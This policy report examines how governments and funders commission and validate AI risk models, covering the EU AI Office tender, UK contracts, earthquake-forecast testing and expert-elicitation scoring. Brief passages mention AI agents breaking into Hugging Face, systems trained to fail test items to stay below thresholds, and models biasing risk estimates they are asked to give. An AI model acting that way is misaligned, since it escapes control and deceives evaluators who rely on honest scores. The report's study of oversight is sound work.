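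Coefficient Giving, which ran the AI essay contest under its old name, Open Philanthropy, accepts applicants from anywhere in the world. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, as listed on an effective altruism website, invited expressions of interest from individuals and organisations by 25 January 2026. The foundation offered to pay for research, training and general running costs in fields that included technical governance, law, policy and strategic analysis. A team could have proposed a risk model as technical governance or strategic analysis, but it would have competed with proposals for training courses and legal research. The listing doesn't include the size of the grants or the winners, so the number of risk models funded is also unknown.

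Open Philanthropy's earlier *A Call for AI Safety Research* sought experimental machine learning research that could clarify and reduce the likelihood of AI systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Such experiments could supply one parameter of a risk model for loss of control, much as the AI Safety Fund's capability tests could for misuse. Someone else would still have to estimate the remaining parameters and the harm.

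Coefficient Giving has enough money to pay for risk models. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated comparison of funders, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at $400 million across 226 grants in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. The average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, more than twice the estimated cost of nine expert panels. The bulletin does not divide the grants by type of work, so readers can't count how many paid for risk models, tests or policy papers. Funders could make this count possible by labelling each grant with its main product.

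Project Tailwind, a newer programme, funds organisations instead of projects. It opened on 9 September 2026 to people who want to found AI safety organisations, according to Manifund, a website that helps donors fund projects. The funder, apparently Coefficient Giving, offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage and up to $200 million or more for expansion. It has set no deadline and automatically rejects applications that seem to be written by AI or have nothing to do with catastrophic risks.

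A founder could use such money to keep a permanent team of modellers, as car insurers do with their crash-test institute. The founder would have to propose the team, or find the idea on the funder's list of organisations it would like to see. A funder that wanted a specific risk model could instead write a call for the estimate it needs, starting from the online list of unsolved problems that Ziosi and colleagues maintain. That list includes who is best placed to work on each problem.

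## Government contracts for AI risk models

Foundations that fund AI safety usually let applicants propose the work. In 2025 a regulator, the European Commission, instead specified the work it wanted, beginning with a risk model. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, offers six contracts, or lots. Five cover one kind of risk each, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9,080,000, about the size of the AI Safety Fund. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

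In late 2024, the Commission's AI Office had first tried the cheaper method of inviting evaluators to submit abstracts of their published work to a workshop on AI risks (BABL AI, *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*). The AI Office could learn from the abstracts which methods existed, but the evaluators had no duty to adapt their methods to the AI Act.

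### What the contractors must deliver

Contractors for the five risk lots run workshops with the AI Office. Each series must produce a risk model, risk scenarios and matching thresholds, which guide the choice of tests. The contractors also build new tests that stay "private to the Commission", fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and report template for assessing risk.

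The contractors carry out larger studies on request, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make an AI system give dangerous help, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Modellers need evidence from uplift studies to estimate how far AI moves a success rate from 2% towards 3%. The contractors also brief the AI Office regularly on new AI systems, incidents and safeguards.

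The notice doesn't define a risk model or require probabilities. One winning bidder's list of deliverables includes "threat models", which usually describe who might attack and how. Unless the detailed specifications require more, a contractor could arguably satisfy the Commission with well-researched scenarios that include no likelihoods.

### From a risk model to a threshold

A threshold is presumably the test result at which the AI Office would start to treat a system as dangerous. To set one, a modeller has to work backwards from a loss to a score. In the invented example of criminals attacking firms, suppose that there are 300 attacks a year and that 2% succeed when the criminals' AI system can solve 30% of a set of hacking exercises. The modeller estimates that the success rate rises by half a percentage point for every additional 10 points on the test. At a score of 40%, the expected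 loss is

300 × 0.025 × $5 million = $37.5 million a year.

If the AI Office will accept a loss of that size but no larger, the threshold is 40%.

If the success rate actually rises by a full point for every 10 points on the test, a system at the threshold would lead to losses of $45 million a year, and the threshold should have been 35%. Testing more systems would not reveal the mistake, because a system gets the same score whichever estimate is correct. An outsider could find the mistake only by examining the risk model.

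How much loss is acceptable is a political choice, and modellers have no special authority to make it. But the Commission has asked for thresholds from workshops that its contractors organise, so a consortium could make the choice by default. To avoid this, the contractors could give officials the expected loss at each score and let them choose the limit.

### The teams that won

*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives the budget for each lot. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced on 2 February 2026 that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group announced its own award four days later (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

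| Lot | Budget (€ million) | Contractors named in the two announcements |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | 1.80 | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| Cyber offence | 2.00 | None |
| Loss of control | 1.80 | None |
| Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red-teaming |
| Sociotechnical risks | 1.20 | Technopolis, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
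| Software for testing agents | 1.08 | None |

The CBRN budget is €600,000 a year for six organisations and four kinds of weapon. On the assumptions used earlier for SaferAI's cyber work, a panel of nine experts for one risk model would cost about $81,000. One panel for each kind of weapon would take roughly half of one year's budget, which also has to cover building tests and running red-teaming exercises.

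Government contracts can save money by reusing existing work. SecureBio (2026) plans to fit established tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and to write new ones for threats they don't cover. It will also measure how human experts perform, so that the AI Office can tell whether a score of 40% is typical of a student or a specialist. SecureBio already had a contract for biological tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If both governments use similar tests from the same supplier, a flaw in those tests could mislead both.

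Sociotechnical risks include discrimination, threats to free speech and damage to democratic processes. Technopolis will develop a modelling approach, tools for identifying risks, a technical compliance toolkit and a system of regular monitoring reports. Sociotechnical risks are not among the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess, so the Commission may get less material from companies about them than about cyberattacks or weapons. A risk model for discrimination would also need a different structure from one for a pathogen, because an AI system that wrongly rejects 1% more applicants from one group causes harm through thousands of small decisions, none of which looks like an accident on its own.

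### Who can bid

SamuelK works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts. He complained that standard consultancies win AI tenders by default because they know the paperwork, and he advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner. He also thought bidders needed at least one significant earlier project. These are his recommendations rather than official tender rules, and his company sells bidding help, though he offered his own for free.

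The two awards only partly support his description. FAR.AI was founded in 2022 and leads a team of specialists in AI safety and biosecurity. Technopolis fits the description better, since it had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. That experience should save time, but it may also make Technopolis slow to notice a risk that the Code does not adequately cover.

Both awards went to groups. A researcher with a good method for one parameter would have had to join a consortium before the deadline, and an outsider with a competing method for the whole problem has no contract. The notice specifies one risk model per lot, so the Commission will have several teams working in parallel on different risks, but apparently no two teams whose models of the same risk it can compare.

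The description of the work in the notice contains no award criteria. A British contract shows how such criteria can operate. In Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, the buyer gave quality a weight of 70, price 20 and social value, meaning wider benefits such as jobs or training, 10. Suppose one bidder earns 80% of the marks for quality and asks for £500,000, while another earns 70% and asks for £400,000. If the cheapest bid gets all 20 marks for price and others get marks in proportion, the first bidder scores

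0.8 × 70 + 20 × 400,000 / 500,000 = 72

and the second scores 49 + 20 = 69. With equal marks for social value, the buyer pays 25% more for the better proposal. But the marks for quality go to a written plan. Neither bidder has yet built anything the buyer could check, whereas CDC could score a flu forecast against the season.

### Conflicts of interest

A contractor that also depends on AI companies might prefer a threshold that their systems can meet. SecureBio has such ties, through the AI Safety Fund's support for its Virology Capabilities Test and its own access to Anthropic. These ties don't show bias, and the test could just as easily embarrass the companies. Few organisations know enough about both AI and virology to do the work, so a regulator that excluded everyone with industry ties might have nobody to hire.

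A government can at least require bidders to disclose conflicts of interest. For a separate project, the European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots*, the same directorate-general includes a declaration on conflicts of interest among the tender documents. The Commission learns about a contractor's ties from such a declaration, but readers of a later risk assessment do not unless the Commission publishes it. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, described in its published reanalysis how it had screened teams for such ties.

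### Ownership and secrecy

The Commission's service contracts normally give the EU ownership of the results, while contractors keep their rights to tools they built before the contract. If the safety tender follows this pattern, the Commission could give the risk models to a new contractor in 2029 without asking FAR.AI or Technopolis. SecureBio would still own the Virology Capabilities Test. An insurer that wanted to adapt one of the risk models would have to ask the Commission.

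The Commission has good reasons to keep the new tests private. Suppose a system can solve 45 of 100 exercises and the threshold is 40%. A developer that had seen the exercises could train the system to fail ten of those it can solve. The system's score would drop to 35%, but criminals could still use it for nearly everything it could do before. Some questions about pathogens might also help an attacker directly.

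These reasons don't apply equally to the risk model. A reader who learns that the modellers assumed a 2.5% success rate at a score of 40% can't use this to cheat on the test, but could point to evidence that the rate is higher. The notice requires secrecy only for the tests. The Commission could therefore publish the structure of each risk model, most of its estimates and the experts' reasons, and withhold the tests and any details that would help someone carry out an attack. SaferAI has already published its method for cyber risks in roughly this way.

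The Commission could arrange a confidential peer review, like the Health Effects Institute's, for the parts that must stay secret. The notice does not list one as a deliverable. The AI Office helps run the workshops, so its staff should understand the assumptions well, but their involvement also makes them poor judges of whether those assumptions are right.

### The link to enforcement

Unlike most of the commissioned work described so far, the European tender was designed to have a committed user. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, the AI Office monitors compliance, and under Article 92 it can evaluate an AI system itself. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a company to comply with its obligations, add safeguards or restrict a system's availability. The European Commission gives these three articles as the reason for hiring contractors.

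The powers took effect in August 2026, seven months after Technopolis held its first meeting with the AI Office. None of the risk models appears to be public yet, and no public order to a company appears to be based on one. Before a contractor's estimate could affect a company, the AI Office would have to use the risk model to choose a test and a threshold, evaluate a system, and decide whether the result justified action. The contract commits the AI Office to receiving a risk model, but officials can set it aside at any of these stages.

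If the Commission restricts a system, the company will want to see the reasoning. A company that loses sales because its system scored 41% has a strong incentive to challenge the estimate behind the 40% threshold. This could bring the first serious outside scrutiny of a commissioned risk model, but the company would have an interest in finding only the mistakes that make the risk look too high.

The AI Office publishes some of its own thinking. In February 2026 the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced an article by staff of the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre on how to learn enough from tests without burdening companies too much. The article grew out of a workshop in April 2025, before bidding for the tender closed, so the contractors probably contributed little to it. The Commission notes that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Nine of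 them work at the AI Office, so it has people able to judge what the contractors deliver.

Some national authorities in the EU could buy a risk model but might lack the experts to tell whether it is good. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned that member states were short of money and were losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute.

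### Britain's review contract

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) contracted SaferAI on 2 October 2025 to review the AI Security Institute's methods of risk assessment, for £63,542.92 before tax (DSIT, *Justification*, 2025). DSIT therefore paid for criticism of existing methods rather than a new risk model. At an assumed £800 a day, the money would cover about 79 days of work, or four people for a month.

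DSIT invited no competing bids, saying that for technical reasons only one supplier could provide the service. This is doubtful, because bidding for the European tender had closed five weeks earlier, and its winners include other organisations that offer risk or threat modelling, such as Technopolis and GovAI. But a full competition could easily have cost DSIT and the bidders a large part of £64,000 in staff time. SaferAI was qualified to review the institute's methods because it had a modelling method of its own, but for the same reason it had an incentive to prefer similar methods.

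The award notice contains little beyond the title of the review, and has no list of questions, deadline or commitment to publish. A private review can still help the institute correct its mistakes, but outsiders who read its assessments would not know which weaknesses SaferAI had found or whether the institute had dealt with them.

Contracts can also produce public reports. The same department agreed to pay an organisation £720,000, more than eleven times as much, to recruit and support the experts behind the International AI Safety Report, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). That report, which is public, summarises research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. DSIT could also have asked for a public version of SaferAI's review, at little additional cost.

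### A three-year specification

The European contracts run to the end of 2028. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, it will double nine times in three years. Agents that could complete one-hour tasks at the start would be able to complete 512-hour tasks by the end, which is about three months of full-time work. A test that separates dangerous systems from safe ones in 2026 might be easy for every new system in 2027, and the threshold attached to it would then be useless.

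The Commission has allowed for some of this. It fixed the kinds of deliverable but left their content to be decided in the workshops, and it can order new studies when something unexpected happens. The AI Office should learn from the regular briefings when an assumption has gone out of date. But the budget doesn't grow when the Commission orders more studies, and three unplanned ones at €200,000 each would use up a third of the money for CBRN risks.

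The division into lots is harder to change. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. Two contractors might both include such events, and the AI Office would then count them twice, or each might leave them to the other. The 2024 workshop's list of risks also included major accidents and interference with critical infrastructure, which have no lot of their own in the tender.

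Shorter contracts would let a regulator change the research question more often. DSIT seems to have worked this way when it commissioned *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), which covers only "Phase 1B, Month 2-3". A buyer can redirect or stop such a project after each phase. However, a contractor can hardly recruit a virologist for two months' work, and a risk model that needs yearly updates would require a new contract each time.

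The Commission will face the same problem when the present contracts end. In the first tender, about five months passed between the deadline for bids and the start of Technopolis's work. Unless the Commission opens the next competition well before the end of 2028, there will be a gap when nobody has a contract to update the risk models. At the current rate, the length of tasks that agents can complete would more than double during that gap.

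## Testing a commissioned risk model when the harm is rare

A company that loses sales because of a contractor's risk model will want to know whether the model's estimate was right. Meyers was able to test Mack's method by comparing its forecasts with what 200 insurers later paid. Testing a catastrophe model the same way might mean waiting centuries for one outcome.

### Why waiting does not work

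Suppose one risk model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 under the higher estimate and 0.999 under the lower one. Each quiet year therefore favours the lower estimate, but only by a factor of 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009. The number of quiet years needed to favour it by 20 to 1 is

ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905 = 331.

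Even if the lower estimate is correct, a catastrophe has a 28% chance of happening during those 331 years. One catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 0.01 / 0.001, or 10 to 1, which would cancel the evidence from about 254 years without one.

The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of the harm stays the same. AI systems change within months, so a year without the harm from today's systems is weak evidence about next year's systems.

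Jackson and colleagues point out that showing a risk model is accurate requires comparing it with outcomes, yet these models are meant to help people prevent those outcomes. An actuary can check a flood model against flood records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and even near misses are poorly documented. A commissioner therefore has to accept weaker tests.

### Testing forecasts on smaller earthquakes

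Great earthquakes are too rare to test forecasts against, so seismologists use smaller ones. In 2000 the Southern California Earthquake Center formed a working group on Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM). The organisers encouraged researchers to submit differing models, hoping competition would be more useful than one consensus model, according to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013).

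*Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) describes the rules. Forecasts covered California and its surroundings, divided into 7,682 cells about 10 kilometres across, and sorted earthquakes into 41 ranges of magnitude. A complete forecast contained 314,962 numbers, one for each combination of cell and magnitude range. Researchers had to submit their forecasts by 1 January 2006, and the test ran for the next five years.

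The group chose a minimum magnitude of about 5 because it could expect at least 20 such earthquakes in five years, but only about two of magnitude 6 or more. The difference follows from a well-established law,

log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually between 0.8 and 1.1. If b is 1, each additional unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer.

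By the end of 2010, 31 earthquakes had reached the minimum magnitude. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) counts 17 forecasts in the experiment, and *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) counts 19. Some of the forecasts covered only southern California.

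One of the group's tests compares the total number of earthquakes with the number forecast. It rejects a forecast if the chance of a total at least as extreme, in the same direction, is below 2.5%. A model that predicts 20 earthquakes would fail if 31 occurred, because the chance of 31 or more is 1.3% if earthquakes are independent of one another. Another test uses the model to simulate many possible five-year records and checks whether the real record is unusually improbable under the model compared with the simulated ones.

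The assumption that these earthquakes were independent is doubtful. In April 2010, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck northern Mexico, inside the test region, and Lee and colleagues thought that 16 of the other 30 earthquakes could be associated with it. Researchers could submit separate forecasts that excluded aftershocks, but deciding which earthquakes are aftershocks is hard. Anyone counting AI incidents would face a similar choice, because one flaw in a widely used system could cause dozens.

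### Which forecast was best

Lee and colleagues compared seven forecasts by the probabilities each had assigned to the 22 cells where earthquakes occurred. They first rescaled every forecast to the same total, so that no forecast could score well just by predicting more earthquakes everywhere. The table shows four of the seven. A log-likelihood closer to zero is better.

| Forecast | Cells where it gave the highest probability | Average probability | Log-likelihood |
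|---|---|---|---|
| Helmstetter and colleagues | 4 | 2.84% | −114 |
| Wiemer and Schorlemmer | 6 | 2.66% | −129 |
| Holliday and colleagues | 8 | 2.45% | −123 |
| Ward, from ground movement | 0 | 0.65% | −141 |

A forecast that spread its probability evenly would have given each cell 0.29%, so the best forecasts did about ten times better than chance. But the winner depends on the score, since Holliday's team most often gave the highest probability, while Helmstetter's did best on the other two measures. Wiemer and Schorlemmer had given a chance of about 1 in 6 million to one cell off northern California where an earthquake occurred. That cell accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap between their log-likelihood and Helmstetter's. The logarithmic score for flu forecasts penalizes overconfidence in the same way.

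Zechar and colleagues also found that Helmstetter's forecast was the best, whether or not they included aftershocks. The forecast used the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above since 1981 to predict where larger ones would occur. So in the official comparison, a forecast based on small, common earthquakes was better than the alternatives at predicting earthquakes almost three units of magnitude larger, which are roughly 900 times rarer if b is 1. But only one of the 31 earthquakes was above magnitude 7, so the test provides little evidence about how well the forecast predicts the largest ones.

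Forecasts that did well in the first five years did not always do well in the next five. When Strader and colleagues repeated the test for 2011 to 2015, Helmstetter's forecast and several others predicted too many earthquakes, although their maps still matched where the earthquakes happened. Two US Geological Survey forecasts that Californians use to assess earthquake hazards passed in both periods, but they tended to predict too few earthquakes over the 40 years from 1967.

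### From one experiment to permanent testing centres

RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), runs testing centres in several countries. Modellers submit their forecasts before the test period begins and can't revise them afterwards. An independent source supplies the earthquake data, and the centre keeps the original data so that it can repeat any test. These rules also prevent hindsight from influencing a forecast's design, which can happen when a modeller builds the forecast from old data and tests it on more recent earthquakes whose rough locations they may already know.

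Researchers submitted 91 forecasts to the Japanese centre, covering periods from one day to three years. The Italian experiment began on 1 August 2009 with 18 forecasts covering five or ten years, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010). Strader and colleagues reported in 2017 that hundreds of forecasts were under test. The variety of RELM's forecasts was also useful, because later researchers could combine them to try to improve on Helmstetter's, as *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California* (2021) describes.

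A commissioner could test part of an AI risk model by comparing forecasts with what later happens. In the invented example of criminals attacking firms, teams could forecast the number of attacks in each industry, country and range of losses, and a testing centre could compare the forecasts with a year of reports. This would show which teams understood ordinary attacks.

It would not show which team was right about a loss above $1 billion. Even seismologists have trouble extrapolating that far. At four earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more a year, the law above implies one of magnitude 8 or more about every 60 years if b is 0.8, but only about every 500 years if b is 1.1. Local data can narrow the range of b. AI modellers have no comparable law connecting small losses to large ones, and a catastrophe might have a different cause from everyday crime. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake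 Forecasts for California* (2009) assumes that the size of an earthquake doesn't depend on where it happens, so its model uses the locations of small earthquakes to forecast where large ones will occur. Nobody has shown that data on thousands of invoice frauds can be used in the same way to forecast where an attack on a power grid will occur.

Data would be another obstacle. Jackson and colleagues report that public databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI was involved, and that sources disagree widely about the damage from the same kind of incident. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, it will also become harder to observe what they would have achieved without it.

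### Seven risk assessments of one ammonia store

Another way to test a risk assessment is to commission it more than once. From 1998 to 2001 the European Commission funded ASSURANCE, a project in which seven teams assessed the same ammonia store. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the results.

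All seven teams had the same plant documents and could visit the site once. Each chose its own methods, but all had to assess eleven agreed accidents, such as the rupture of a pipe or tank. For some accidents, the highest estimate of the yearly frequency was more than 10,000 times the lowest.

Much of the difference arose because the teams understood the question differently. For one pipe, some teams considered a length of 10 metres and others 900. One assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed constant use. Only some included valves. Even teams that consulted the same source of failure data sometimes took different figures from it.

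The coordinators then fixed details such as the length of the pipes, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Failure of the connection to a delivery truck | 25,000 | 14,000 |
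| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Shared assumptions removed nearly all the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe but little of the disagreement about the truck connection. One team had divided the connection failure into four causes, had data for only one, and guessed the other three. Those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the ratio would have been 40. The disagreement about the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold when it recalculated.

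The teams also disagreed about the damage. If a pressurised tank ruptured in still weather, one team expected the gas to be potentially lethal up to 570 metres away and another up to 3,800. For the large refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanished at once, while others assumed that the surrounding concrete wall still held the liquid.

Despite this, the six teams that estimated probabilities agreed at first that the truck's tank was the least likely to fail, and they largely agreed on the most likely accidents. The seventh team counted how many independent safeguards would have to fail, without considering how reliable each was, and placed a failure of the truck's tank among the most likely accidents. An inspector could have used any of the six probability rankings to decide which equipment to check first. The results would have been less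 useful to a town planner deciding how far away to allow houses, because they gave very different distances.

Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise in which the teams' results differed by much more than each team's own error range. A commissioner who buys a single risk model with a narrow error range might therefore greatly underestimate how much another contractor's answer would differ.

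### Repeating the exercise for AI

The European Commission apparently has only one contractor for each kind of AI risk. It could pay several teams to estimate the yearly loss from the same kind of ransomware attack, first with their own assumptions and then with shared ones. If the estimates ranged from $5 million to $500 million in the first round and from $20 million to $60 million in the second, most of the disagreement would have come from how the teams had defined the attack. The Commission could then remove that disagreement by specifying the attack more precisely.

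Comparing the models would be harder if the teams structured them differently. One team might multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success, while another might use a Bayesian network. The Commission would have to specify the output, such as the chance of more than $1 billion in losses in one year, even if it let the teams choose their methods.

A benchmark like ASSURANCE can reveal disagreement between teams but not a mistake they share. The accidents in question had not happened at the ammonia store, so Lauridsen and colleagues didn't know which team was closest to the truth. If a shared source of failure data had been ten times too optimistic, teams that relied on it would have agreed on the wrong answer. ASSURANCE also took three years, which is too slow for AI, though a benchmark with a single scenario could be much quicker.

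### Testing one part at a time

An analyst who can't test a whole chain of events may be able to test one link in it. One link in the ammonia assessments was how far the gas spreads after a leak, which researchers can test by releasing ammonia deliberately. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* reports that between 2021 and 2024, 21 teams compared their models with sensor readings from field trials of the 1980s and 1990s. The teams supplied 27 sets of results, and the exercise also helped plan new large releases in the United States, according to the *Jack Rabbit III* page of ADMLC, a British modelling committee.

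For AI, Jackson and colleagues suggest using uplift studies in the same way. Researchers would run a randomised trial with novice hackers and compare the improvement with the figure in the risk model. They should do this before adding the new results to the model, since evidence used to build a model can't be an independent check on it.

Testing a part can require far fewer people than testing the whole. In the invented example, AI raises the success rate of attacks from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

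(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

attempts in each group. For 2% and 3%, this comes to about 3,800. But the overall increase could come from a single stage of the attack at which AI raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. A trial of that stage alone would need about 290 attempts in each group.

When stages are tested separately, small errors can compound into a large one. If the estimated success rates for three stages are each 25% too high, the overall success rate will be 95% too high. Volunteers in a trial may be less determined than criminals, and real defenders change their tactics during an attack. No ethical trial could include the final stages of a biological attack. An uplift study also can't measure how many people would attempt one.

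Testing a model's parts also can't reveal that the modeller has left one out. In their own rough ranking, Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty, above differences between the programs that calculate how gas spreads. That definition depended on whether the concrete wall around the tank was still standing, which better field trials would not have settled.

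### Checks inside the model

For parameters that no experiment can test, Jackson and colleagues propose checking how the result responds to changes in the inputs. If doubling a parameter hardly changes the expected loss, an error in that parameter matters little. If a small change makes an acceptable risk unacceptable, a commissioner should not rely on the result until someone has better evidence for that parameter.

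They also suggest Shapley values, which divide a result among its causes by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. In the invented example, AI raises the expected loss from $20 million to $45 million by increasing both the number of attacks and their success rate. If the increase in attacks comes first, it adds $10 million, and the higher success rate then adds $15 million. In the reverse order, the success rate adds $10 million and the number of attacks adds $15 million. Each cause therefore has a Shapley value of $12.5 million, the average of the two amounts.

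A modeller can repeat the Shapley value calculation with estimates from another panel of experts. If the same parameters matter most both times, a funder has some reason to pay for research on them. But both panels could be using the same bad model. For example, a calculation that left out the cost of a week-long power cut could give stable Shapley values and still miss most of the damage.

### Paying experts for surprisingly common answers

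Many of the numbers in an AI risk model come from experts, and a proper scoring rule can't reward honest answers about events that may not happen for centuries. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't need the outcome, which he called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert chooses an answer and predicts how many of the others will choose each one. An expert who chooses answer k receives

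ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

where x̄ⱼ is the share of experts who chose answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is the expert's own prediction, and α is a positive weight. The part before the plus sign rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The rest penalises inaccurate predictions.

Suppose ten experts say whether the chance of a certain disaster is above 1% a year. Four say yes and predict that 40% of the group will say yes. Six say no and predict 20%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 26.4% for yes and 71.3% for no. A yes therefore earns

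ln(0.40 / 0.264) = 0.42,

and since those four experts predicted the split correctly, they lose nothing. A no earns ln(0.60 / 0.713) = −0.17, and the inaccurate prediction reduces this to −0.28 if α is 1. The minority scores better because yes was more popular than the group had expected.

The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more yeses than an expert who believes it is no. She therefore expects yes to be more common than the group's average prediction, so yes is her best answer. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the group is large, its members have similar background assumptions, and she expects the others to be honest too. It would be doubtful for a group as small as SaferAI's nine-member panel for its ransomware model.

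### A proposal to set developers' fees this way

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum to price the risk of AI disasters that private insurers can't cover. A government programme would insure developers of the most powerful AI systems and charge them a fee for every training run. The government would estimate the harm from each disaster and get the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout argues that developers could then reveal what their private information implies about the risk without revealing the information itself.

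Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and all 50 survey respondents believe it has a 1% chance. If the government charges a developer the average estimate times the cost, the fee is $100 million. A developer that reports zero lowers the average to 0.98% and saves $2 million. Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh this gain, or leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee.

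Leaving out a developer's own answer when setting its fee doesn't prevent collusion. If five developers agreed to report zero, the other four's answers would lower each developer's fee by about $8.2 million. Trout replies that each developer could raise its rivals' fees by breaking the agreement. He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent. Respondents could not poll other experts just before the survey, because their predictions must come from their own knowledge of the subject. He accepts that the method needs more empirical testing.

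### Predicting the other group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring is simpler. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of another group, which is in turn trying to predict theirs. If everyone expects the others to study the evidence carefully, the most natural forecast is the one the evidence supports. The Forecasting Research Institute used a related incentive in its existential risk tournament.

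Reciprocal scoring and the Bayesian Truth Serum can fail to reward a forecaster who knows something the others don't. Suppose she has seen confidential test results and puts the risk at 5%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%. Under reciprocal scoring, she earns more by saying 1%. The Bayesian Truth Serum lets her report her belief separately from her prediction of the others' answers, but her answer earns nothing if she is the only one of 50 to give it and the group predicted that 2% would. A commissioner looking for a warning that most experts have missed would need to collect the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

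Neither method can detect an error that everyone shares. In the tournament, both groups thought an AI system was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paying them to predict each other's forecasts would have rewarded them for agreeing, and the mistake came to light only because the forecasts could be checked against the outcome.

Simulated experts make this problem worse, because agreement among the five specialists that SaferAI simulated with a single AI system is weak evidence that their estimates are right. Jackson and colleagues also warn that such estimates are circular, because they come from the kind of system whose risk is in question. A more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers.

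These scoring methods could therefore help test whether experts consulted for an AI risk model answered honestly and thought about the question. They would not show whether the experts' probability was close to the true one, or whether the modeller asked about the right steps.

### What the 2026 workshop recommended

Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper considered validation and updating to be among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. They did not agree on how much testing is enough. Jackson and colleagues prioritise reviewing how other fields judge the quality of their risk models and designing experiments that test individual parts of a model.

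Several of its recommendations would make the tests above easier. Modellers can't count smaller incidents unless companies report them, so Jackson and colleagues propose shared reporting systems and legal protection for those who report in good faith. Participants cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. An AI version could collect near misses as well as accidents, though a voluntary system would still undercount them.

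Outsiders need to see the assumptions and evidence behind risk models to compare them. The paper recommends tiered disclosure, with general findings shared widely and sensitive details shared only with trusted technical bodies. A second team could then repeat a calculation without instructions for an attack being made public. The paper also recommends building up independent organisations that can verify risk models. One of its research priorities is assigning evaluators to developers at random, which would give evaluators less reason to please the developers they assess.

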